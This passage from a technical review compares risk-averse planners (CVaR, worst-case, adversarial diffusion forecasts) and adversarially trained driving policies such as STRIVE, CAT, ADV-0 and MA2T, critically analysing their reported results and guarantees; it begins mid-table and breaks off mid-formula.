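|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64 | As in training | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| Nowhere | 64 | 25% slower | 0.44 ± 0.02 |
| In the planner | 64 | 25% slower | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| In the predictor (RAP) | 64 | 25% slower | 0.34 ± 0.02 |
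| In the planner | 1 | 25% slower | 0.46 ± 0.02 |
| In the predictor (RAP) | 1 | 25% slower | 0.34 ± 0.02 |

The slower pedestrians nearly doubled the ordinary system's cost, and RAP removed about half of that increase. RAP's advantage is clear with one forecast, but the error margins overlap with 64. Its benefit is therefore mostly that it needs less computation on the road, since planning time grew in proportion to the number of forecasts.

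Some of RAP's advantage may also come simply from caution. When pedestrians behaved as they did in training, the car strayed slightly further from its target speed with RAP than with the risk-averse planner. The results don't include collision counts, so they don't show how many accidents a cost difference of 0.12 would prevent.

### RAP on recorded traffic

Nishimura and colleagues also trained RAP on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, using scenes in which two road users interact. They treated one as the ego vehicle and forecast the other. They used no planner in this test, and measured the difference between the average cost of four pessimistic forecasts and the CVaR estimated from many ordinary forecasts.

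| Risk level | Final error, best of 16 forecasts | Average risk error | Average size of risk error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 3.81 m | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Worst 50% | 5.32 m | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Worst 5% | 10.13 m | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Worst case | 11.58 m | −0.22 | 0.60 |

The error in metres grows by design, because the forecasts move away from what people usually do. RAP's risk estimates were almost right on average for settings up to the worst 5%, although they could be well off in individual scenes. RAP underestimated the risk at the extreme setting, where the constraint requires $q$ to put all its weight on the highest-cost futures while the KL term pulls it back towards the ordinary ones. Nishimura and colleagues warn that RAP may be inadequate for extremely unlikely but catastrophic events, which are among the main reasons for using a pessimistic forecast.

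In this test, the encoder received only the ego vehicle's past motion, to avoid leaking information about the future. It therefore had to predict where the ego vehicle was going. In one example, it predicted the wrong path and forecast a vehicle moving into that path. Some of the pessimistic forecasts were also physically unrealistic.

Training the original predictor for this test took 6 hours and 20 minutes on one graphics card. The new encoder took another 4 days and 10 hours, because each training step needed 64 forecasts, and later 256, to estimate the risk.

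### Steering forecasts towards a collision

Zhao and Soatto object to CVaR and worst-case planning because both can give ordinary behaviour little or no weight. They prefer to plan with expected cost and add adversarial forecasts to the normal ones. Their predictor, MotionDiffuser, is a diffusion model they trained on about 160,000 scenes from nuPlan. It starts each forecast from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible set of paths remains. At every step, the network estimates the direction in which the paths $y$ become more probable given the scene $s$, written $\nabla_y \log p(y \mid s)$.

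For an adversarial forecast, the program changes this direction to

$$\nabla_y \log p(y \mid s) \;-\; \lambda\, \nabla_y D(y, \pi).$$

$D$ is the distance between the car's candidate plan $\pi$ and the predicted path of the road user that comes closest to it, averaged over the forecast. The added term pulls that road user's predicted path towards the car's, while the original term keeps the motion realistic. The adversarial forecast depends on the plan, so if the car plans to slow down, the predicted pedestrian may arrive later. The method requires no collision recordings or retraining.

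The planner then computes the expected cost under the mixture

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1 - w)\, p_{\text{normal}} + w\, p_{\text{adversarial}}.$$

With $w = 0.8$, the planner scores each plan on two normal and eight adversarial forecasts. This value is a setting that controls how strongly the planner reacts to the adversarial forecasts, not an estimate of how often people behave dangerously.

Zhao and Soatto say that guidance can produce dangerous behaviour absent from the training data. In their formula, though, the adversarial distribution is the normal one multiplied by a factor that favours collisions. Like the reweighting adversaries in the theory section, it therefore can't produce behaviour that has zero probability under the normal distribution. A neural network rarely assigns exactly zero probability to anything, but it may be unreliable for motions far from its training data.

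### Closed-loop scores

Zhao and Soatto added these forecasts to PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that generates plans with different speeds and positions in the lane, simulates each one and picks the best. They tested it in the nuPlan simulator on three kinds of scene. In the first, a pedestrian beside the road either runs or walks slowly across it. The second adds several normally driven vehicles. In the third, another vehicle runs a red light.

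The simulator scores each drive from 0 to 100. A drive scores 0 if the car is at fault in a collision, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. Otherwise, the score depends on safety margins, progress, comfort and traffic rules.

| How the planner scores a plan | All scenes | One pedestrian, fast | One pedestrian, slow | Pedestrian and vehicles | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
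| Constant-velocity forecast | 66.2 | 53.3 | 82.8 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Expected cost | 79.5 | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| CVaR, worst half | 83.5 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Worst case | 79.4 | 91.9 | 49.0 | 81.3 | 86.5 |
| Expected cost, no forecast collisions allowed | 81.6 | 74.4 | 92.8 | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| Expected cost, collision probability up to 10% | 81.8 | 71.3 | 100.0 | 80.7 | 79.2 |
| Mixture of normal and adversarial forecasts | 86.6 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 85.5 | 87.2 |

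The mixture has the best overall score, but it beats CVaR only in the pedestrian scenes. With the red light, the two are tied. Limiting collision probability did not improve results there, and Zhao and Soatto suspect this is because any plan that broke the limits already had a high expected cost.

Worst-case scoring was by far the best with a fast pedestrian and by far the worst with a slow one, so the overall ranking depends on how often each type of pedestrian occurs. Zhao and Soatto weight them equally. In the scenes with one pedestrian, worst-case scoring would beat the mixture if fewer than about 26% of pedestrians were slow.

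### Why pure pessimism fails with a slow pedestrian

Slowing down is cautious when the pedestrian runs but dangerous when the pedestrian walks slowly, because the car then arrives just as the pedestrian steps in front of it, often too late to stop. With a slow walker, the car should keep going or speed up slightly, because it will pass before the pedestrian reaches its lane.

A pessimistic planner can fail to account for how likely each outcome is, as an example with invented costs shows. Suppose the pedestrian walks in nine of ten normal forecasts and runs in one. If the car keeps its speed, it hits the pedestrian only if they run. If it slows down, it hits them only if they walk. Any collision has a cost of 100.

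| How the planner scores a plan | Keep speed | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 90 |
| CVaR, worst half | 20 | 100 |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial forecasts only | 100 | 100 |
| Mixture, 80% adversarial | 82 | 98 |

Worst-case scoring can't distinguish between the plans, even though one of them leads to a collision in nine forecasts out of ten, so a minor term such as comfort determines the choice. Adversarial forecasts alone have the same problem, because guidance can generate a colliding pedestrian path for either plan. In the mixture, the adversarial forecasts add 80 to both plans' scores, so the choice depends on the normal forecasts. If the pedestrian is fast, braking may avoid every path that guidance can produce, and then the adversarial forecasts favour braking.

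The measured scores fit this explanation. Zhao and Soatto varied the mixture weight in the scenes with one pedestrian.

| Share of adversarial forecasts | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.6 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 62.1 |

Replacing the last two normal forecasts with adversarial ones lowered the score by 25 points and made the planner perform worse than one that assumed constant velocity. The strength of the guidance made little difference, since the score was 87.1 at $\lambda = 0.25$, 0.5 and 1. Zhao and Soatto suggest that this is partly because the planner's cost has an upper limit, so making a collision more certain does not raise the cost further.

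But worst-case scoring did much better with slow pedestrians when there were other vehicles on the road. In those scenes it got 78.2 when the pedestrian was fast and 81.3 on average, which implies about 84 when the pedestrian was slow, compared with 49.0 without other vehicles. It also beat CVaR in these scenes. Zhao and Soatto don't explain why the score was higher with other vehicles.

### A comparison that favours the mixture

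Zhao and Soatto tried six mixture weights but only one level of CVaR. A weight of 40% would have scored 83.4 with one pedestrian, slightly below CVaR's 84.1. CVaR over the worst half can at most double the weight of a dangerous forecast, which is mild for a risk-averse planner. With a fast pedestrian, the score rose from 59.2 using expected cost to 68.3 using the worst half and 91.9 using the worst case. A level between the worst half and the worst case, such as the worst 20%, might have matched the mixture while still handling the slow pedestrian correctly.

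The competing planners also had less information because they received only normal forecasts. Ten of these have just an 18% chance of including a behaviour with a probability of 2%, and a planner can't react to a runner who isn't in its sample, however it combines the costs. The experiment therefore changes both the forecasts and the rule for combining them, so it can't show which produced the gain. Giving CVaR the mixture's forecasts wouldn't settle this either, because the worst half would usually be five adversarial forecasts, and planning with only adversarial forecasts failed. A better test would give the other planners several hundred normal forecasts and try several levels of CVaR.

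Zhao and Soatto built their own test scenes because the competing planners all scored between 91 and 92 on Val14, the standard nuPlan benchmark. Every scene contains someone who breaks the rules, and the slow pedestrian is the only direct test of overcaution, so the results don't show whether the mixture causes needless braking in ordinary traffic. The results also have no margins of error, so the 3.1-point lead over CVaR is hard to judge.

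Standard benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how a planner handles aggressive traffic. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) added aggressive cut-ins and braking to 25 scenes from Val14 and compared two planners on them. The planner that drove better in normal conditions lost more of its score in the altered scenes.

A test's design can guarantee that a planner using expected cost will do badly. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) includes a pursuit game with dangerous areas that give a reward of 10 with probability 90% and a loss of 90 with probability 10%. The average is zero, so a planner that uses expected cost has no reason to avoid these areas, while CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes counts the full loss. CVaR planners did better in this game and in three other simulated tasks, none of which involved driving.

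### Other planners from 2025 and 2026

Worst-case planning doesn't always cause delays. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) simulates a car crossing a junction with one other vehicle. A diffusion model generates sensor errors that could make the car crash. At each step, the planner simulates 200 such errors, keeps the 40 cases in which the vehicles come closest, and maximises the car's smallest distance from the other vehicle across those 40 cases.

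In 130,000 simulations each, this planner had 11 collisions and a simple car-following controller had 29. The planner also missed the time limit slightly less often, in 85.6% of drives compared with 86.7%. But the limit was so tight that both usually missed it, so the miss rate is a poor measure of overcaution. Wang and colleagues also didn't test expected cost or CVaR with the same samples, so the gain may come from a better planner in general.

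The "worst case" here is milder than its name suggests, because only 1.4% to 27% of the generated errors led to a collision, depending on where the other vehicle came from. In three of the four directions, fewer than five of the 200 samples would be crashes on average, so most of the 40 selected cases would be near misses.

*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses CVaR over ten forecasts from a diffusion model. The tail is set to the worst 10%, which is one forecast, so at each moment in the plan the safety term counts only the forecast with the least clearance. This makes the method closer to worst-case planning than to the CVaR planner of Zhao and Soatto.

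In 100 scenes from the Waymo data, the new planner finished 96% without a collision or leaving its route, compared with 67% for DIPP, which plans around one forecast. On Argoverse 2, the new planner finished 92% and DIPP 93%, and DIPP travelled further on average (30.7 metres against 26.4). Other traffic replayed its recorded motion in both tests.

Most of the gain on the Waymo data probably has little to do with risk. When Meng and colleagues replaced the forecasts with the assumption that everyone keeps their speed and rate of turn, the success rate fell only from 96% to 91%. When they removed the neural network's initial guess for the car's own controls, it fell to 66%, about the same as DIPP's. Using 5, 10 or 20 forecasts gave success rates of 94%, 96% and 95%, which are too close to tell apart with 100 scenes.

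*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) compares a CVaR planner with one that limits the probability of breaking a safety constraint. Both used forecasts from Trajectron++. The CVaR planner broke the constraint less often (0.015% of cases versus 0.045% in one scene, and 0.131% versus 0.334% in another), but its plans were more conservative. The test used new forecasts from the same predictor, so it can't show how either planner performs when the predictor is wrong.

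Using the tail of the forecasts can also reduce unnecessary margins. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses past forecast errors to calculate a clearance that a plan should keep with a chosen probability. On nuPlan data, CVaR over sampled forecasts gave much tighter bounds on clearance than a single forecast and still reached the chosen probability. The guarantee doesn't extend to closed-loop driving, where the car's actions change which situations it meets.

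In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) argue for using CVaR instead of the single worst forecast because one extreme or faulty sample can dominate a worst-case score and make a robot brake or take a detour when nearly all other forecasts are safe. Drawing more samples makes this more likely. A forecast with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing among ten samples and an 87% chance among 200, so a worst-case planner becomes more cautious when a faster computer lets it draw more samples. The CVaR estimate converges as the number of samples grows.

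The simulations didn't include a worst-case planner, but they compared CVaR with average risk in passages that moving obstacles could block. For both risk measures, a safety filter simulated each command for a short time and rejected those that came too close to an obstacle. With this filter, the robot succeeded in all 60 runs using CVaR and in 59 using average risk. Without it, the CVaR planner succeeded in only 11, so the filter clearly mattered more than the choice of risk measure.

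Han and Zhu also ran their planner on DynaBARN, a public benchmark for robots among moving obstacles. The planner reached an official success rate of 80%, while two standard planners that don't use CVaR reached 93% and 97%.

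## Simulation with learning traffic: driving policies trained against an adversary

Pessimistic forecasts change only the planner's predictions of what other cars will do. In a simulator, an adversary can also control one of those cars while the ego vehicle is learning. The motion predictor then proposes plausible paths for that car instead of forecasting traffic for the planner, and the adversary picks one that is difficult for the ego vehicle to handle.

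The ego vehicle usually learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Its policy $\pi_\theta$ is often a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into steering, throttle and braking, without an explicit forecast. If $J$ is the total reward for a drive (the return) and $\psi$ describes the adversary's behaviour, the game is

$$\max_\theta \, \min_\psi \; J(\pi_\theta, \psi).$$

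The maximum comes first because $J$ is a reward instead of a cost.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017. Their adversary applied disturbance forces to a simulated robot while the robot learned to move. Both learned by trial and error, with one held fixed while the other improved, in alternation. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer applied the idea to driving in 2018, although Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *CAT* that the 2018 study covered only one traffic scenario.

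Realistic attacks are harder to generate in traffic than against a robot's balance, because a hostile car needs a whole path that looks like driving, while a push consists of only a few numbers. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (Nie et al., 2026) reports that an adversary of the older kind failed to converge when trained from scratch to produce such paths. Later methods therefore start from a model that has already learned how people drive.

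### STRIVE: hard scenes with a way out

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) introduces STRIVE, a method built around such a model. The model is a network trained on nuScenes to jointly predict the motion of all vehicles in a scene. As in AgentFormer, a code $z_i$ represents one possible future of vehicle $i$. The network computes the probability of each code from the past motion $X$ and the map. A decoder turns the codes into accelerations, and a simple vehicle model turns the accelerations into paths.

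STRIVE searches over the codes instead of moving positions directly. It minimises

$$L_{\text{collide}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i \log p(z_i \mid X) \;+\; \text{other penalties},$$

where $L_{\text{collide}}$ falls as some vehicle approaches the ego vehicle. The other penalties keep the scene close to the recording and discourage the surrounding vehicles from hitting each other or leaving the road. The program doesn't choose an attacker in advance. It gives most weight to whichever vehicle comes closest to a collision.

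The weight $\gamma_i$ is nearly zero for the attacker, so its code may be very improbable. Rempe and colleagues had to allow this because the training data contain no collisions, and a strong penalty made collisions difficult to cause. The learned probabilities therefore restrain the bystanders more than the attacker, but the decoder and vehicle model still limit how the attacker can move. STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard as attackers limited only by a vehicle model (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area in fewer scenes (10.8% against 16.5%).

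Some of these crashes are impossible to avoid, for example when several cars box in the ego vehicle. STRIVE runs a second search that keeps the other vehicles close to their adversarial paths and looks for a plausible ego path that avoids a collision. If it finds none, it discards the scene. For a rule-based planner, the attack caused a collision in 27.4% of the scenes tried, compared with 1.2% in the unmodified scenes, and the second search found a way to avoid 86.8% of those collisions.

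The filter is lenient because the second search uses every vehicle's movements over the next six seconds, whereas a driver who sees only the past might have no reason to brake until it is too late. The search can also fail to find a safe path when one exists.

Rempe and colleagues then retuned the planner's settings, such as its maximum speed and the way it calculates collision risk.

| Scenes used for tuning | Collisions in ordinary scenes | Collisions in hard scenes |
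|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary and hard | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for each, with a learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% |

No single group of settings could suit both kinds of scene. The learned switch, which chooses between settings using the last two seconds of traffic, removed the loss of performance in ordinary driving. Many of the remaining crashes were head-on or from behind, and no setting could prevent them because the planner couldn't change lanes. The team generated the hard scenes before retuning, so the test doesn't show what a new search against the improved planner would find.

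### KING and CAT: attacks that follow the learner

KING (Hanselmann and colleagues, 2022) also generates hard scenes for training. It passes gradients through a vehicle model to bring the adversarial car closer to the ego vehicle. Zhang, Li and colleagues object that this requires simulating the policy forward and passing gradients back through the environment, which isn't always possible. STRIVE doesn't need gradients from the planner, but it averaged 153 seconds per scene in their tests. At that speed, 10,000 training scenes would take almost 18 days on one machine.

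Their own method, closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), replaces the long search with a choice from a list:

1. Take a recorded scene and let DenseTNT, an existing motion predictor, propose 32 future paths for one opposing car, each with a probability $P_i$.
2. Retrieve the ego vehicle's paths from its last five drives through the same scene.
3. Score each proposed path by its probability and by how likely it is to hit those ego paths.
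4. Drive the opposing car along the path with the highest score, let the ego vehicle learn from the encounter, and store its new path.

The score for path $i$ is

$$P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j^{\text{ego}}\, \alpha^{k_{ij}},$$

where $P_j^{\text{ego}}$ is the likelihood of stored ego path $j$ and $k_{ij}$ is the first time step at which the two cars overlap. If they never overlap, the term is zero. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a collision after eight seconds counts 45% as much as an immediate one, because distant forecasts are less reliable.

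The probability $P_i$ keeps the opponent plausible. If the five ego paths are equally likely and we ignore the discount, an opponent path with a probability of 10% that hits two of them scores 0.04, while one with a probability of 3% that hits all five scores only 0.03. CAT therefore chooses the first path, which is more likely to occur but less certain to cause a collision.

Choosing from the list took 3.3 seconds per scene and caused about as many crashes as STRIVE (69% against 66%, for a policy trained on ordinary traffic). However, the opposing car follows its chosen path without reacting during the drive, and the adversary adapts only between drives.

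Zhang, Li and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenes from the Waymo data and tested them on another 100 in MetaDrive, an open driving simulator.

| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, traffic attacked by CAT | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
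| CAT, updated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Attacks generated only once gave about 42% of CAT's improvement in both kinds of traffic, so it helped to update the attacks as the policy learned. Hand-written attacks nearly matched CAT in the attacked scenes, but the policy trained on them completed ten percentage points less of its route. The attacked scenes somewhat favour CAT, because the same method generated the traffic for training and testing.

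### ADV-0: an adversary that lowers the whole return

CAT's adversary is designed only to cause crashes, while its driver is also rewarded for progress. Nie and colleagues argue that this mismatch hides other failures. In their system, ADV-0, the adversary minimises the same reward that the driver maximises. The driver earns one point for each metre of progress, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 points if it crashes or leaves the road.

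An adversary that tries to lower the ego vehicle's return can gain by blocking a junction until the vehicle stalls. When Nie and colleagues selected attacks by crashes alone, 57% led to a crash and 8% to another failure. When they selected attacks by estimated return, 51% led to a crash and 21% to another failure, and the ego vehicle's average return was lower (29.9 against 34.6).

To keep the traffic plausible, ADV-0 penalises the adversary for departing from a fixed traffic model. Let $G_\psi$ be the adversary's distribution over paths $Y$ and $G_{\text{ref}}$ that of the original DenseTNT. The adversary solves

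$$\max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G_\psi}\big[-J(\pi_\theta, Y)\big] - \tau\, \text{KL}(G_\psi, G_{\text{ref}}).$$

As with the KL penalty in the theory section, the ideal solution reweights the original paths, here by $e^{-J/\tau}$, so it can't add a manoeuvre that the traffic model rules out.

Finding the true return of each path would require a separate simulation. ADV-0 compares the path with the ego vehicle's last five stored drives through that scene:

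$$\hat J(Y) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} R\big(Y_j^{\text{ego}}, Y\big).$$

The function $R$ adds up progress along the stored path, stops if the two cars' rectangles overlap, and applies the same rewards and penalties. For a scene the ego vehicle hasn't driven before, the program first runs the policy once in recorded traffic.

This estimate assumes that the driver won't react to a new attack. Nie and colleagues checked it with 12,800 full simulations. The estimate ordered pairs of clearly different attacks correctly 80% of the time and picked the most damaging of 32 candidates 61% of the time. That was accurate enough for training, since replacing the estimate with full simulations lowered the average crash rate only from 0.240 to 0.237.

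### Learning from pairs of attacks

Choosing from a fixed list becomes less useful as the driver improves, because fewer of the proposed paths cause any trouble. ADV-0 therefore also retrains the network that proposes them. It uses preference learning, a technique developed for fine-tuning language models on human judgements. The program takes two proposed paths and labels the one with the lower estimated return as the winner, $Y_w$, and the other as the loser, $Y_l$. It uses a pair only if the estimates differ by more than a set margin and the paths are far enough apart. Training then minimises

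$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w)} - \log\frac{G_\psi(Y_l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the winner becomes more probable relative to the original traffic model and the loser less so.

At regular intervals during training, the program fixes the driver, generates new pairs and updates the adversary. It then fixes the adversary and trains the driver against the new traffic. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the driver, because the adversary affects it only through the traffic.

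Nie and colleagues prove that fitting these preferences recovers the ideal adversary, but the proof assumes that preferences are random, so that either of two paths with nearly equal returns may be preferred. In the program, the path with the lower return is always preferred. The loss for a pair therefore keeps falling as the network moves the probabilities of the two paths further apart, and it has no minimum at the ideal distribution. In practice, the number of updates partly determines how far the adversary moves from ordinary traffic.

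ADV-0 samples each attack on the driver from 32 candidates, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\hat J/\tau}$. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, it always picks the candidate with the lowest $\hat J$. This produced a weaker driver than $\tau = 0.1$ did, probably because the attacks were too hard for the driver early in training. A temperature of 5 also did worse, because the attacks became too random to expose specific weaknesses.

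The best setting, $\tau = 0.1$, was still quite harsh. If the formula uses unscaled returns, an attack that reduces the driver's progress by one metre more than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The useful randomness would then come almost entirely from choosing between attacks with nearly equal returns.

The hand-written attacks support the same conclusion. They caused crashes in 70% of scenes against a policy trained on recordings, while ADV-0 caused them in 41%. Yet policies trained against the hand-written attacks performed worse than those trained with ADV-0 or CAT, because a policy learns little from a crash it couldn't have avoided.

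### Crash rates in familiar and unfamiliar traffic

Nie and colleagues trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, five times each, on 400 Waymo scenes. They tested every policy on the same 100 other scenes in MetaDrive, with five kinds of traffic. One kind of traffic came from SAGE, a 2025 attack method that none of the policies had trained against. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a crash.

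| Training method | Average | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 traffic | CAT traffic | SAGE traffic | Hand-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 0.240 | 0.159 | 0.289 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.217 |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 0.258 | 0.167 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.270 | 0.239 |
| CAT | 0.279 | 0.183 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.307 | 0.261 |
| Hand-written attacks | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.331 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.279 |
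| Recordings only | 0.320 | 0.209 | 0.374 | 0.368 | 0.339 | 0.310 |

Policies trained with ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every kind of traffic, including CAT's own attacks, so they hadn't just learned to handle one opponent. Training with CAT achieved about half of ADV-0's improvement over training on recorded traffic. The rest came about equally from targeting the whole return and from retraining the adversary.

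The advantage was less consistent for individual algorithms. With TD3, the algorithm used in the original CAT experiments, ADV-0's policies crashed in 18.7% of drives in recorded traffic and CAT's in 16.0%. All the policies faced the same 100 scenes, so repeating the training doesn't show how much the results depend on which scenes were chosen.

Regularly updating the adversary during training seems to reduce crashes. In a smaller comparison using TD3, Nie and colleagues trained one adversary against the initial driver and then left it unchanged. The driver trained against this fixed adversary crashed in 37.8% of drives, compared with 34.4% for a driver trained on recordings and 25.5% for one trained against a regularly updated adversary.

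The ADV-0 evaluation also used 500 recorded scenes with natural hazards, such as very small gaps, hard braking or unusual paths. With reactive traffic, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of drives, compared with 83% for those trained with CAT and 90% for those trained on recordings. Avoiding a crash would have required very hard braking 34%, 45% and 70% of the time, respectively. These tests come closest to natural surprises, but near misses exclude collisions and the results don't include a crash rate, so a policy could in principle have fewer near misses because it crashed more often.

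Nie and colleagues also fine-tuned two neural planners that had learned by imitating human drivers. The average crash rate fell from 0.357 to 0.263 (26%) for PlanTF, which scores several possible paths, and from 0.396 to 0.305 (23%) for SMART, which builds a path step by step. Fine-tuning introduced both the adversary and explicit penalties for crashing, which the planners had not trained on before. Without a comparison planner fine-tuned on ordinary traffic with the same penalties, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the adversary.

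### Why ordinary driving improved

Predictors trained on altered histories usually became less accurate on normal ones. ADV-0's policies, by contrast, crashed less in ordinary traffic than policies trained on recordings (15.9% against 20.9%). The crash rate was lower for all six algorithms, though for one by only 0.3 percentage points. ADV-0's policies also completed more of their routes (74% against 69%), so they hadn't become safer merely by stopping.

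One likely reason is that the simulator computes the consequences of each attack, whereas training on altered histories keeps the recorded future even when the two no longer match. When an adversary makes a car cut in, the ego vehicle either brakes in time or crashes, and the reward is based on that outcome.

Hostile traffic also makes the training scenes more varied. Four hundred recordings is a small set for reinforcement learning, and a policy that sees them repeatedly can memorize the timing of particular cars. Nie and colleagues found that retraining the adversary narrowed the gap between performance on training and test scenes. A much larger collection of recordings might provide some of the same benefit.

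The driving policy was also poor to begin with. It crashed in a fifth of ordinary scenes, so it still had basic skills to learn, and the attack gave it more practice at braking and yielding. Predictors such as AgentFormer already fit normal data well, so adversarial training had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse.

Tuning a driving system for hard scenes can make its ordinary driving worse. This happened with STRIVE's rule-based planner, which had only a few settings to adjust, until the team added separate settings for hard scenes. A neural policy can learn different responses to different situations without having to switch between settings.

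### What ADV-0's theorems guarantee

Nie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game converges to a unique Nash equilibrium. Each round of exact updates multiplies the error in the estimated values by at most $\gamma$, the discount applied to rewards one step later. The proof assumes that the adversary chooses again at every step and that the driver's objective includes the KL penalty, whereas the actual program fixes the hostile path before the drive and leaves the penalty out of the driver's reward. The program also trains its neural networks by gradient steps, which can cycle or stall. None of the five longer training runs diverged, which is reassuring but does not show that they converged to an equilibrium.

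A second theorem concerns performance on real roads. It bounds the return there from below:

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\text{KL}(G_\psi, G_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the return against the adversary and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible size of a return. The proof first writes the difference between the two returns as a sum over time steps. At each step, a change in the traffic distribution can alter the expected future value by at most $2V_{\max}$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Adding up the steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Pinsker's inequality then replaces the total variation distance with $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$.

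At the discount used in the experiments, $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is $140\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. It exceeds $V_{\max}$ when the KL divergence is above about 0.00005. Above about 0.0002, the bound is lower than the worst possible return, so it gives no information. Nie and colleagues report a "KL drift" of 0.27 in their longer runs. If that is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty is about 73 times $V_{\max}$.

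Much of this looseness is avoidable because the adversary draws only one path per drive. The difference in crash probability between two traffic distributions is then at most their total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits to 0.37 at a divergence of 0.27. A policy that crashes in 29% of drives against the adversary would therefore crash in at most 66% under the original traffic model. This bound is informative but still far too weak to certify a car.

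The proof assumes that DenseTNT's traffic closely approximates real traffic, and the bound has no term for the difference. If a common kind of dangerous driving is missing from the model, the bound can fail on real roads whatever the KL divergence is.

The bound also doesn't justify using an adversary, because it is tightest when the KL divergence is zero, which means training on the original traffic model. Distributionally robust optimisation would give a more relevant guarantee. If the adversary found the worst distribution in a KL ball, and real traffic lay inside that ball, the real return couldn't be lower than the return in training. But ADV-0's adversary chooses from 32 proposals using an approximate score, so nobody knows how close it comes to the worst case.

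### Adversarial training inside end-to-end models

An adversary can instead attack a driving model's sensors and internal signals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, tried this on UniAD and VAD, neural models that turn camera images into a planned path through intermediate stages such as detecting vehicles and predicting their motion.

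MA2T adds small perturbations to the images and to the signals between stages. Training follows the usual min-max pattern, but it chooses all the perturbations to raise the total loss instead of each stage's own loss, because errors in two stages can partly cancel each other. MA2T also adjusts the weight of each stage during training so that no single stage improves at the expense of the others.

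On nuScenes, a standard gradient attack on the images raised UniAD's average planning error from 1.08 to 2.43 metres. MA2T lowered the error under attack to 1.72 metres but raised the clean error to 1.28 metres. By the break-even rule used for predictors, MA2T lowers average error only if at least 22% of inputs are under attack. It still did better than ordinary adversarial training, which had clean errors of 1.38 to 1.46 metres. In a separate test on images with natural disturbances such as frost and snow, MA2T reduced the average planning error by 0.15 metres.

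VAD gained much less. Its error on clean images rose from 0.73 to 1.08 metres, while its error under the same attack fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. The trained model apparently did better under attack than on clean images, which is odd and casts doubt on one of the figures.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran both models in CARLA with noise added to the camera images. The driving score rises with route completion and falls with infractions.

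| Model | Original, clean images | Original, attacked images | MA2T, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

The article's text gives VAD's last score as 26.87, which would mean the defence barely helped. Even without the defence, the attack hardly affected UniAD's score. The table also omits how the defended models drive on clean images, so we don't know whether the defence makes ordinary closed-loop driving worse.

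The clean error probably rose for the same reason as in many predictors, because the recorded path remains the target when the images change.

### Self-play without a designated adversary

In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all the cars, and each tries to reach its own destination. Difficult encounters arise when cars need the same space, for instance where two lanes merge. As the policy improves, so do its opponents. However, the game isn't zero-sum, because a crash is bad for both cars and neither tries to cause it.

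Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap. Each car scores 1 point for going through while the other waits, 0 for waiting, and −10 for a crash. An adversary limited only by physics always goes, so the ego vehicle learns always to wait. In self-play, where both cars run copies of the same policy, they might learn that the car on the right goes first, which avoids both crashes and deadlock.

That convention fails if people don't follow it. If a human driver goes anyway with probability $p$, going is worthwhile for the ego vehicle only if

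$$(1 - p) - 10p > 0,$$

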